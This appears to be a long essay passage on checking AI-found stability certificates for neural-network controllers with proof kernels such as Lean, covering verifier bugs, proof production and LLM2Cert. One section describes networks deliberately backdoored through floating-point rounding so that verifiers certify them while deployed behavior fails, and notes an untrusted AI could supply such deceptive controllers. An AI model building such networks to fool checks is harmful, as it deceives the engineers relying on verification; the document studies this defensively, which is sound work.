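This design goes back to Nicolaas de Bruijn, whose Automath project began checking mathematics by computer in the late 1960s. Under what is now called the *de Bruijn criterion*, a proof assistant should output complete proofs that a small independent program can check. The core, or kernel, of the proof assistant HOL Light is roughly 400 lines of code, and one checker for Metamath is about 350 lines of Python. Lean's kernel supports a richer logic and has several thousand lines of C++. People have found bugs even in kernels, but several independently written kernels can check the same complete proof.

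The same idea works outside logic. A *certifying algorithm* returns evidence along with its answer. For example, if a program returns 13 as the greatest common divisor of 754 and 1,001, along with the equation 13 = 4 × 754 − 3 × 1,001, we can check the answer without knowing how the program found it. Both numbers are multiples of 13, and any number that divides both also divides 4 × 754 − 3 × 1,001, which is 13, so no common divisor is larger than 13.

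*Proof-carrying code* applies the idea to software from an untrusted source. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys safety rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro credit the method to George Necula's 1998 thesis and say it was first used to prove properties such as type safety, which means that no operation receives data of the wrong kind. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, but in Necula's design they do have to trust another program, which translates the code and the rules into the statement to be proved. A mistake in this translation could make a valid proof worthless, and the same problem arises with neural networks.

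### Errors in the verifiers in use

α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch, a machine-learning library with more than a million lines of code, and usually on a graphics processor. Like nearly all such tools, it computes in *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding is only one source of error, since a program this large can also contain ordinary programming mistakes.

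Such mistakes are hard to notice. If a verifier accepts a property and no other tool finds a counterexample, the property may be true, or the verifier may be wrong. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built test cases with known answers. They trained 26 small classifiers on random data and planted counterexamples, which are inputs close to a given example where the network's answer changes. One term in the training loss made the network wrong by a small margin at the planted inputs, while another corrected any errors that a gradient-based search could find. They then searched again with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, ran a second suite of attacks, and kept the 206 counterexamples that neither search found.

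Three of the four verifiers they tested accepted some of these false properties:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT accepted up to 10 of the 20 false properties of networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its mean.
- The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 29 of 38 false properties of networks with tanh units or the transformer architecture.
- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou accepted none, though neither could handle transformers.

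The first error came from a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. The library's code handled only neighbouring windows that don't overlap, and it computed wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers have fixed the error. Marabou's developers suspect that its error comes from the interaction with a commercial optimiser, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown. Comparing different verifiers is the usual safeguard, but it can miss errors in shared code because both tools can give the same wrong answer.

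No verifier accepted a false property of the fully connected ReLU networks, the kind closest to most of the controllers discussed here. This is encouraging, but a finite set of tests cannot prove a verifier sound. The field's annual competition has adopted the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) says that all the instances have counterexamples, so a verifier that accepts any of these instances probably has a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) adds a residual network, in which some connections skip layers.

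### Correct about the wrong network

A verifier without bugs can still mislead, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show. Verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network computes in floating point. In single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits,

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = 0$$

when a computer adds from left to right, because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of the additions matters too, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1 in either precision. A graphics processor may choose a different order from an ordinary processor.

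Szász and colleagues added a unit that computes such a sum to a handwritten-digit classifier, designing it so that its output could make the network give wrong answers. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, with the same weights. Another network's behavior depended on the order of additions. On one graphics processor setup, it worked normally when images arrived in batches of ten but failed when they arrived one at a time.

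They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. A configuration passed if it never declared the network robust. All ten passed on the easiest of the three networks that respond to the order of additions. Six failed on the second, and all ten failed on the hardest and on the network that responds to precision. The hardest network's backdoor did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so the danger from that network is still theoretical.

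Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not solve this, because the proof would still apply to the real-valued network. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny, and these failures come from networks built to exploit them. But Ammann's proposal is meant to work without trusting the AI that does the search, so if that AI also supplies the controller, the checking also has to catch deliberately deceptive networks.

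### Recording a verifier's reasoning

A branch-and-bound run can record its cases as a tree, with a short proof at each leaf. Suppose that, at one leaf, a violation of the property would require $x + y \ge 3$, $x \le 1$ and $y \le 1$. Rewriting the last two as $-x \ge -1$ and $-y \ge -1$, multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives

$$(x + y) - x - y \;\ge\; 3 - 1 - 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 0 \ge 1$$

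This is impossible, so the leaf contains no violation. The proof consists of the three multipliers 1, 1 and 1, which a few lines of code can check. By *Farkas' lemma*, suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution.

A ReLU network needs one more ingredient. The network $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$ computes $|x|$. To prove that its output stays below 3/2 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1, let $f = \text{ReLU}(x)$. A violation would require $2f - x \ge 3/2$. The tree splits on whether the ReLU is on or off:

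- If it is on, then $x - f = 0$. Adding twice this equation and $-x \ge -1$ to the violation gives $0 \ge 1/2$.
- If it is off, then $f = 0$. Subtracting twice this equation and adding $x \ge -1$ gives $0 \ge 1/2$ again.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover everything the ReLU can do. At each leaf, it also confirms that no inequality has a negative multiplier, that the variables cancel, and that the remaining inequality is false. These checks do not depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

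In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They ran it on 45 of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with four properties each. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of the 180 cases, and the proofs for these cases had over 1.46 million leaves in total.

On average, recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time, and checking them took about 66.5% less time than the original verification. This is direct evidence for the third premise, that checking a proof is faster than finding one, but the saving is modest because checking still took about a third as long.

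The check failed at 77 leaves, spread over 16 of the 113 proofs. Isac and colleagues suspect rounding errors in Marabou. They passed the 77 cases to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right despite errors in some of its proofs. This suggests using a fast numerical tool for most of a proof and a slower, exact one to repair the few steps that fail.

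### How large the proofs get

The 113 proofs averaged about 13,000 leaves. Each leaf may need a multiplier for every equation that describes the network, and an ACAS Xu network has over 300 of them. Stored in full, an average proof would contain about four million multipliers, or roughly 30 megabytes, not counting the intermediate results that the format also records. A computer can handle this easily, but these networks have only 300 ReLUs. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units.

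Isac and colleagues' checker was simple, but it was written in C++ and itself used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in a language that supports exact arithmetic and proofs about programs. They proved that the checker applies Farkas' lemma correctly, so it never accepts a leaf that contains a solution. They also proved that each ReLU split covers all cases and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening ReLU bounds are valid. They have not yet combined these results into a proof that the whole checker is sound.

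This extra assurance made checking much slower. On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds on average to solve a query and produce a proof. The C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average, and the new one took 106 seconds, over a hundred times longer than Marabou took to find the proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose because they are easy to reason about, and expect faster ones to help. Until somebody builds a faster version, the third and fourth premises are in tension, because the checker with the strongest guarantees is slower than the search whose proofs it checks.

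Proof production also covers only part of what a verifier does. The 2022 version of Marabou simplified each query before it began recording the proof, so checking the proof would not catch an error in the simplification. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production works with only some of the tool's features.

For stability proofs, the format's main restriction is that everything must be piecewise linear. The cart with the saturated motor would fit if $V$ were a ReLU network, because $\nabla V$ would then be constant on each activation region and the dynamics are linear on each strip. The robot arm would not fit, because its dynamics contain sines and its controller contains tanh units. A proof for the arm would have to bound each sine and tanh above and below by straight lines on every box, and the checker would have to verify those bounds.

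### Exact sums of squares

Sum-of-squares proofs for polynomial systems have a form that suits a small checker, but the solver's numbers are only approximate. In the earlier example $p = x_1^4 - x_1^2x_2^2 + x_2^4$, the matrix $Q$ depended on a number $\lambda$, and the proof was valid for $\lambda$ from 1/2 to 1. Choosing $\lambda = 1$ puts it at the edge of that range. If rounding turns it into 1.0000001, $Q$ is no longer positive semidefinite and the proof fails, even though the polynomial has not changed.

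A value inside the range leaves room for rounding. If the solver returns $\lambda = 0.7499998$, we can replace it with 3/4 and read off

$$p = \left(x_1^2 - \tfrac{3}{4}x_2^2\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1^2x_2^2 + \tfrac{7}{16}x_2^4$$

A checker multiplies out the certificate's identity in exact fractions and compares coefficients, so the solver need not be trusted. In Lean, the standard `ring` tactic proves such identities, and the kernel checks the result. The method needs some margin in the inequality. The certificate's designer can aim for this, but a polynomial that reaches zero may not allow any. Exact fractions also become long when the matrix is large.

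### From inequalities to stability

A proof that $\dot{V} < 0$ establishes stability only when combined with Lyapunov's theorem. Engineers usually take the theorem from a textbook, but Doll and Shames have proved a general version in Lean, so Lean's kernel can check this part of the argument too.

Their theorem concerns a set $K$ of states, which may be a single equilibrium. Suppose that $V$ is continuous, zero on $K$ and positive elsewhere, and never rises along a trajectory. Suppose also that for some $\delta_0 > 0$ the set $V \le \delta_0$ is compact, which for a finite list of real variables means closed and bounded. Then trajectories that start close enough to $K$ stay close to it. The proof shows that every neighbourhood of $K$ contains a set $V \le \delta$ for some $\delta > 0$. No trajectory can leave that set, because $V$ never rises.

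This argument does not require continuous motion, so the theorem also covers systems that advance in steps and *hybrid* systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. The general set $K$ is useful for certificates that exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. If $V$ falls wherever it exceeds some level $c$, then $\max(V - c,\, 0)$ meets the conditions with $K$ as the set $V \le c$, provided trajectories cannot leave the region where this holds.

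Doll and Shames also prove the *small-gain theorem*, which lets engineers certify a system in parts. Let two subsystems feed into each other, and suppose that they amplify signals by at most $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. If outside disturbances have sizes $e_1$ and $e_2$, the signals in the loop satisfy

$$u_1 \le e_1 + \gamma_2 u_2, \qquad u_2 \le e_2 + \gamma_1 u_1$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives $(1 - \gamma_1\gamma_2)\,u_1 \le e_1 + \gamma_2 e_2$. So if $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$, the disturbances limit how large the signals can grow. For example, if both gains are 1/2, $u_1$ is at most $\tfrac{4}{3}e_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}e_2$. For a large system, two proofs about its halves may be much shorter than one proof about the whole.

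Earlier work formalised parts of control theory. Cohen and Rouhling proved LaSalle's principle in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, and Jasim and Veres proved the small-gain theorem in Isabelle. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) applies Lean to system identification, the fitting of models to measured data. But a proof assistant keeps the trusted base small only if every step goes through its kernel. According to Doll and Shames, KeYmaera X and VeriDrone pass some steps to outside solvers, as does the AI-driven tool in *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026).

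### What remains in the trusted base

A kernel checks proofs, but it does not check whether a definition means what its author intended. The definition of stability, for example, requires a suitable distance $\delta > 0$ for every $\epsilon > 0$. If somebody leaves out the requirement $\delta > 0$ and writes "closer than $\delta$" for the starting states, the condition holds automatically for $\delta = 0$, because no state is closer than zero. Every equilibrium then counts as stable, including a pendulum balanced on its end, and the kernel will accept the proof. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions, though these are far shorter than the proofs.

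The statement to be proved about the particular system needs the same care. In one of Li and colleagues' example programs for α,β-CROWN, the verifier accepts a candidate if a quantity that should be negative is below one millionth. Even a correct proof of this weaker inequality would not by itself prove asymptotic stability. Wu and colleagues' code skipped nearly half the box, and that error was also in the statement given to the verifier.

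The encoding of the network comes next. Engineers typically train a network in PyTorch, export it to an exchange format and load it into a verifier, and each conversion can change the function the network computes. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary mistakes such as swapped dimensions, a different convention for padding the edges of an image, or preprocessing applied in one place but not the other. The network still runs and the certificate still passes the check, but it certifies a different function.

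TorchLean tries to remove these conversions by defining the network inside Lean. It uses one graph of basic operations to run the network, compute its gradients and check bounds on its output. Tools such as α,β-CROWN can still find the bounds, but Lean checks their results against this graph. Some components stay outside the proof. George and colleagues treat the code that runs on the graphics processor as an unverified interface, and they mark results that come from outside numerical libraries, such as rigorous bounds on functions like the exponential.

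The arithmetic has to match as well. TorchLean can interpret the same graph in real numbers or in single-precision floating point, so one can at least state a theorem about the numbers that the computer will produce. A simpler approach is to prove the decrease condition with enough margin to absorb rounding. Suppose that rounding changes the linear cart controller's force by at most $\eta$. At distance $r$ from the equilibrium, the earlier calculation becomes

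$$\dot{V} \le -r^2 + \sqrt{5}\,r\,\eta$$

which is negative wherever $r > \sqrt{5}\,\eta$. With an error of one millionth, the proof fails only within about two millionths of the equilibrium.

This requires a reliable value for $\eta$. By a standard bound, adding $n$ numbers in single precision, in any order, gives an error of at most about $(n-1)\,2^{-24}$ times the sum of their magnitudes. This is tiny for normal weights. For the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ it is about 4, larger than the true answer of 1, so a checker using this bound would have to allow for both behaviours of the backdoored network and could not certify it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the *exact* worst case over all orders is NP-hard, but a safe overestimate is enough here. Alternatively, they suggest fixing the order of operations and having the verifier follow it exactly, or using fixed-point arithmetic,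 where the rounding error has a known limit.

All of these remedies depend on knowing how the deployed computer calculates. The proof also relies on the compiler that builds the checker, the hardware that runs it, and the equations that describe the physical system. A checker of a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code can remove the need to trust the search and the verifier, but the definitions, the encoding and the deployed arithmetic still need separate review. For a neural controller, reviewing them may take more work than reviewing the kernel.

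## How well AI does the searching

Ammann's fifth premise is that AI can do the search. The learners described so far train a certificate by adjusting a network's weights. AI systems can also write a formula for $V$ or the steps of a proof. A formula is usually easier to check than a trained network, and a small checker needs a written proof as its input.

### Guessing a Lyapunov function from the equations

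In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to translate a system's equations into a Lyapunov function, both written as strings of symbols. Training used about a million pairs of systems and Lyapunov functions. Such pairs are hard to collect because most random systems are unstable, and there is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function when a system is stable.

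They therefore worked backwards, choosing $V$ first and then building a system whose stability it proves. They multiplied each component of $-\nabla V$ by a random squared term, which keeps $V$ from rising. They then added random motion at right angles to the gradient $\nabla V$, which can be of any size because it leaves $V$ unchanged.

For example, take $V = x^2 + 2y^2$, whose gradient is $(2x, 4y)$. Moving in the direction $(-2x, -4y)$ lowers $V$, and $(2y, -x)$ is at right angles to the gradient. Multiplying the second vector by $3xy$ and adding it to the first gives the system

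$$\dot{x} = -2x + 6xy^2, \qquad \dot{y} = -4y - 3x^2y$$

The terms in $x^2y^2$ cancel, so $\dot{V} = -4x^2 - 16y^2$. Building this system is easy, but someone who sees only the two equations has to work out that $y^2$ needs a coefficient of at least 2. The simpler guess $x^2 + y^2$ rises at $x = y = 2$.

The method is useful only if $V$ is not obvious from the equations. If every system were simply $-\nabla V$, the model would only have to learn to integrate. Alfarano and colleagues also avoided scaling the added vectors to length one, because that would put the factor $1/\|\nabla V\|$ in the equations and reveal the gradient.

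A model trained this way might still fail on systems that were not built backwards. To test this, the researchers generated random polynomial systems with two or three equations and kept those for which a sum-of-squares solver found a Lyapunov function. With 50 guesses per system, the model solved practically all new systems built backwards and 73% of the systems the solver had solved. Adding 300 solver-made examples of a slightly easier task to the training data raised the 73% to 83%.

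They then tried random systems with no known answer, after discarding those whose linearisation is unstable:

| Random systems | Sum-of-squares tool | LyZNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2 to 5 equations | 0.7% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2 or 3 equations | – | 3.5% | 12.7% |

These percentages are hard to interpret as success rates because nobody knows how many of the systems are stable. The comparison is also unfair to LyZNet, which looks for functions that work on a bounded region. For the non-polynomial systems, the dReal check covers only a ball around the equilibrium, so it does not prove global stability, which is the paper's goal.

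On random polynomial systems, the transformer took about 14 seconds per system to make and verify 50 guesses, while the sum-of-squares tool took over 15 minutes. Alfarano and colleagues also gave 25 master's students in mathematics three solvable problems each, 75 in all, and half an hour to solve their three. The students solved 9%, while the best model solved 84% of the set the problems came from. The model also rediscovered a logarithmic Lyapunov function for the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system.

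Verified guesses can serve as new training data. Training further on 1,000 of them raised the model's success rate on a fresh set of random polynomial systems from 9.6% to 11.9%. Adding 5,000 did not raise it further and made the model worse on the solver's systems.

The largest systems had five equations, and none had a neural controller. Writing out a controller with thousands of weights would make the input far longer than any in the training data.

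### Searching with feedback

The transformer cannot try again after a wrong guess. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores on its own attempts, is one way to use failures. *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it. According to Cao and colleagues, the method generates formulas for $V$, searches for counterexamples and then verifies with dReal, except in a ball of radius 0.05 around the equilibrium. The test systems have up to nine variables.

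Two of these systems are small power grids without controllers. One has three generators and no line resistance, so the energy function for the swing equations already proves it stable. The other has two generators and includes cosine terms of the kind that resistance produces. Because the generators are identical, subtracting one rotor's equation from the other's removes those terms, and the angle between the rotors moves like a damped pendulum. Neither example has the difficulty that Chiang identified in larger grids with losses.

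Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) used a general language model in *BarrierBench*, a set of 100 problems about safety instead of stability. The model proposes a *barrier certificate*, a function $B$ that is non-negative at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and rising wherever $B = 0$, so a trajectory that starts with $B \ge 0$ can never enter the unsafe set. An SMT solver checks the proposal and sends any counterexample back to the model.

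Cao and colleagues added Lean to this loop in LLM2Cert. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the equations and proposes a formula for the certificate and, where the problem requires it, for the controller.
2. The program lists the conditions that the relevant theorem imposes on the certificate.
3. It tests the conditions at sampled states and returns any violation to the model.
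4. It sends each condition to SMT solvers or directly to Lean. The solvers have 30 seconds, and anything they leave open goes to Lean.
5. For Lean, the language model writes a proof. If the proof fails, it receives the error messages and tries again, up to six times within 15 minutes.
6. If a condition fails or stays open, the model proposes a new certificate. It can make five proposals per system within 40 minutes.

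The language model can write only the body of a Lean proof. It cannot change the definitions or the statement, and the program rejects proofs that contain gaps or extra axioms. Without these rules, the model could pass the check by proving something easier. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean the theorems that lead from the conditions to stability or safety.

### One certificate from start to finish

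The paper's running example has two variables and two control inputs, each limited to between −1 and 1:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 + u_0, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -0.3x_1 - 0.2(1 + \cos x_1)\,x_2 - 0.1x_1^3 + u_1$$

Trajectories start within 0.6 of zero and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around the point $(2, 2)$. The model's first reply failed because it wrote "B =" in front of the formula, which the parser did not accept. Its corrected proposal was

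$$B = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2, \qquad u_0 = -\frac{x_1}{1 + x_1^2}, \qquad u_1 = -\frac{x_2}{1 + x_2^2}$$

The barrier is the unit circle. SMT solvers quickly confirmed that the inputs stay within their limits, that $B$ is non-negative on the starting disc and that it is negative on the unsafe disc. None of them could prove the remaining condition, that $B$ rises everywhere on the circle. Z3 and Yices cannot handle the cosine, dReal needs bounds on the variables, which the problem doesn't give, and cvc5 ran out of time.

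In Lean, the first attempt used the name of a theorem incorrectly and the second applied another theorem in the wrong way. The third succeeded. It rewrites the derivative as

$$\dot{B} = 2\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{x_i^2}{1 + x_i^2} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{5}\left(7 - x_1^2\right)x_1x_2 \;+\; \tfrac{2}{5}(1 + \cos x_1)\,x_2^2$$

On the circle, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, so neither square exceeds 1. Each fraction is then at least half of $x_i^2$, so the first term is at least 1. The product $x_1x_2$ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the second term is at least −7/10. The last term is never negative. Therefore $\dot{B} \ge 3/10$.

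A person can follow this proof easily, and it probably did not need Lean. Every point on the circle has both variables between −1 and 1, so adding those bounds would not have changed the claim, and dReal could then have been run on the condition too.

### What LLM2Cert verified

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems. They took 80 from earlier work, modified 11 existing ones and designed 14 new ones with five to ten variables.

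| Configuration | Problems verified |
|---|---|
| SMT solvers and Lean, with feedback | 81 |
| One proposal, no feedback | 63 |
| Lean only | 60 |
| SMT solvers only | 57 |

The version with one proposal does better than either verifier alone because its runs could use both. Feedback accounts for the other 18 successes, and how much it helps depends on what it contains. In a separate test on 26 conditions whose first Lean proof had failed, the language model repaired one proof when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and 21 when the program sorted the errors and suggested relevant theorems.

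Existing tools were applicable to 51 of the problems. Together they verified 19 by their own standards, which may allow a tolerance or exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Only 11 of these certificates passed when Cao and colleagues required the exact conditions everywhere. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 under the exact conditions, although the other tools solved two problems that it did not.

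Most of LLM2Cert's successes concern safety or sets that trajectories cannot leave. It verified 29 of the 38 problems about stability or the region of attraction. It did better on problems from earlier work (66 of 80) than on the newly designed ones (8 of 14). The new problems have more variables, but the language model's training data may also have included published Lyapunov functions for some of the older ones.

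The number of variables again says little about difficulty. One of the new problems has ten:

$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + \tfrac{1}{4}x_{i+1} + \tfrac{1}{20}\,\frac{x_{i+2}}{1 + x_{i+2}^2}$$

where the variables form a ring, so that $x_1$ follows $x_{10}$. The obvious choice $V = \|x\|^2$ works. The first term contributes $-2V$ to the derivative, and the other two add at most $0.5V$ and $0.1V$, so $\dot{V} \le -1.4V$.

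### How much of each proof Lean checks

The 81 verified certificates involve 296 conditions. SMT solvers settled 253 of them, and Lean's kernel checked proofs of only 43. Of these 43, the solvers had failed to settle 21, the program had sent 19 straight to Lean, and three had no suitable form for a solver. For 52 certificates, Lean checked none of the conditions. The trusted base of the full system therefore includes four SMT solvers, each far larger than a proof kernel.

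In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the language model had 15 minutes per condition and proved every condition in Lean for 64 of the same 81 certificates. A user who trusts only Lean's kernel would therefore lose 17 certificates, and verification would take about ten minutes per successful certificate instead of two.

Which tool does better depends on the kind of system. SMT solvers settled all 41 polynomial systems, usually within seconds, while Lean settled 30. On the 40 systems with sines, exponentials or similar functions, Lean succeeded on 34 and the solvers on 18. Lean may therefore be more useful for neural controllers with tanh units, which belong to this second group.

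### The one neural controller in the benchmark

Nearly all of the benchmark's controllers are short formulas. One problem includes a ten-variable Hopfield network, a type of neural network, but as the system to control. The only problem that comes with a neural controller is a pendulum balanced upright, which Cao and colleagues took from Zhou, Quartz and colleagues' work on neural Lyapunov functions. The controller is a single tanh unit:

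$$u = -20\tanh(23.3\,\theta + 5.27\,\omega)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $\omega$ is the angular velocity. The problem asks for a region of attraction. LLM2Cert verified eight of the 12 problems of this type, but the paper reports results only by type, so it does not show whether the pendulum was one of the eight.

One can prove this controller stable by hand, in much the same way as for the cart. With the benchmark's parameters, the pendulum obeys

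$$0.0375\,\dot{\omega} = 0.736\sin\theta - 0.1\,\omega + u$$

Take the kinetic energy plus the integral of the force that would act on a motionless pendulum:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.0375)\,\omega^2 + \int_0^\theta \big(20\tanh(23.3s) - 0.736\sin s\big)\,ds$$

The controller's push is stronger than gravity at every angle, so $V$ is positive away from zero and grows without limit. The gravity terms cancel in the derivative, which leaves

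$$\dot{V} = -0.1\,\omega^2 - 20\,\omega\,\big(\tanh(23.3\theta + 5.27\omega) - \tanh(23.3\theta)\big)$$

Since tanh is increasing, the large bracket has the same sign as $\omega$, so $\dot{V} \le 0$. LaSalle's principle then shows that the pendulum settles upright from every starting state. The benchmark requires a $V$ that strictly decreases, so this formula would need a small correction. Still, people can do the search that the benchmark's only neural controller requires.

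### AI proofs about software

AI has written far longer proofs about computer programs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a DeepMind team used AlphaProof Code to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaProof, learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

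The team verified the compiled program, a list of instructions for an Arm processor, so the result does not depend on the compiler. AI agents first wrote Lean definitions of what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. They then drafted specifications of the encryption, with 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematics behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines show that the instructions meet the specifications. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

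Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that most of their effort went into specifications, not proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a similar division of work. Its system, CryptoProver, is given the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts, then writes the internal specifications and proofs itself. It verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for \$467. Its proofs are for Verus, a verification tool that relies on an SMT solver instead of a small kernel.

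These results are strong evidence that AI can carry out very long proof searches, but they transfer only partly to neural controllers. Programs have their own version of a Lyapunov function. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, for example, repeats a division until the remainder is zero. The function here is the remainder, a whole number that falls with every step and is never negative, so the algorithm must stop. This function was easy to find because the designer had a reason to expect the algorithm to stop, whereas training a neural controller doesn't supply a reason that a proof could follow.

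Programs also divide into parts. Once we have proved that a function meets its specification, we can use the specification in proofs about the rest of the program without referring to the function's code. The whole proof can then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the program. Stability, however, depends on the controller and the physical system together, and a dense network has no obvious parts with simple specifications of their own.

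The statements also differ. A processor instruction is an exact rule for changing a finite number of bits, whereas the decrease condition is an inequality over infinitely many states, and bounds on it get looser with each layer of the network.

Software proofs could still help close one of the gaps in the trusted base. A proof like the one for Signal could show that a compiled controller computes exactly the function in the certificate, including its rounding, though it would not show that the grid settles.

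### Joining the neural controller, the search and the kernel

LLM2Cert nearly combines all three parts of Ammann's proposal. Cao and colleagues believe it is the first system to use Lean in both finding and verifying such certificates. But the largest neural controller in its benchmark has only one unit and controls a pendulum with two variables.

Other tools handle larger controllers but don't produce proofs that Lean's kernel can check. Hyperlyve certified the four-variable robot arm, whose controller has 256 tanh units, and Yang and colleagues reached eight variables with smaller networks. TorchLean can check bounds on a network's output in Lean, which is part of what such a proof would need.

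A language model is unlikely to close this gap by writing proofs line by line. LLM2Cert's model can write at most about 16,000 tokens, or word fragments, in one reply. That suits short arguments like the one about the unit circle, but the box-by-box proof that the robot arm needs would be very long. It seems more practical for the AI to choose the certificate, a numerical verifier to compute the bounds, and another program to turn those bounds into steps that Lean can check. Cao and colleagues also see promise in combining their system with tools that train neural certificates.

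## What a checked certificate leaves unproved, and the other routes

Suppose an AI found a Lyapunov function for a neural controller on a power grid, and Lean's kernel accepted the proof. The theorem would still establish only one property of one set of equations over one region of states, and any of these could differ from what the engineers need.

### Wrong equations, wrong region, wrong property

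Take a single generator that feeds power through a line into a grid so large that the grid's own frequency never changes. The swing equations reduce to

$$\dot{\theta} = \omega, \qquad M\dot{\omega} = p - D\omega - u(\omega) - B\sin\theta$$

Here $u$ is a neural controller whose output increases with $\omega$ and is zero at $\omega = 0$, and $p$ is the turbine's power minus the local load. With $B = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the rotor has a stable equilibrium at $\theta^* = 30°$ and an unstable one at 150°. The energy function is

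$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}M\omega^2 - (\cos\theta - \cos\theta^*) - p\,(\theta - \theta^*)$$

with angles in radians. At the unstable equilibrium $V = 0.685$, so the certificate covers the states around 30° with $V$ below 0.685.

**Changed load.** A factory next to the generator switches off, and $p$ rises to 0.8. The stable equilibrium moves to 53° and the unstable one to 127°, and the limit on $V$ drops to 0.170. Under the old load, a rotor at rest at 135° was inside the certified set and would have swung back, but now it moves further ahead and falls out of step. If $p$ rises above 1, there is no equilibrium.

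**Unmodelled delay.** The cart's linear controller was proved stable from every starting state. If its measurements are out of date by a time $\tau$, the force becomes $-x_1(t-\tau) - x_2(t-\tau)$. A steady oscillation at frequency $\nu$ is possible when $\nu^4 = 1 + \nu^2$ and $\tau = \arctan(\nu)/\nu$, which gives $\tau \approx 0.71$. With any longer delay, the oscillations grow. This threshold is only about a tenth of the cart's oscillation period without delay. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the measurements are current.

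During a short circuit the line carries no power, so the turbine accelerates the rotor. If we ignore damping and the controller, the rotor gains kinetic energy $p(\theta - \theta^*)$, which cancels the last term of $V$. When the protection equipment clears the fault, $V$ is therefore $\cos\theta^* - \cos\theta$. With $p = 0.5$, this exceeds 0.685 once the rotor has passed 80°. Damping and control delay this, but a long enough fault still pushes the state out of the certified set. The theorem then no longer applies, and a lightly damped rotor falls out of step.

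**A certificate can prove the wrong property.** Suppose the generator sends 0.8 units of power over two identical parallel lines, each with $B = 1$ and a thermal limit of 0.6. Each line carries 0.4. If one of them trips, the rotor starts its swing with $V = 0.096$, well below the limit of 0.170, and settles at 53° as the certificate guarantees. But the remaining line now carries 0.8 and overheats. The grid is stable only until the protection equipment disconnects that line too. To rule this out, engineers need a separate proof that the flow stays below 0.6.

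### Dickson's criticism

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that gaps like these will defeat most attempts to prove AI systems safe in the physical world. He mainly criticizes Tegmark and Omohundro's paper and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Ammann co-wrote. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that AI systems come with a model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that produces a guarantee relative to both.

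Dickson makes five points:

- Proofs apply to symbols, and any model of a physical system is an approximation.
- The most serious threats, such as engineered viruses and misinformation, are too complex to model.
- Even a perfect model needs data about initial conditions that nobody can collect.
- AI will help with proofs, but not soon with modelling, where most of the difficulty lies.
- A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of us is the one in the proof.

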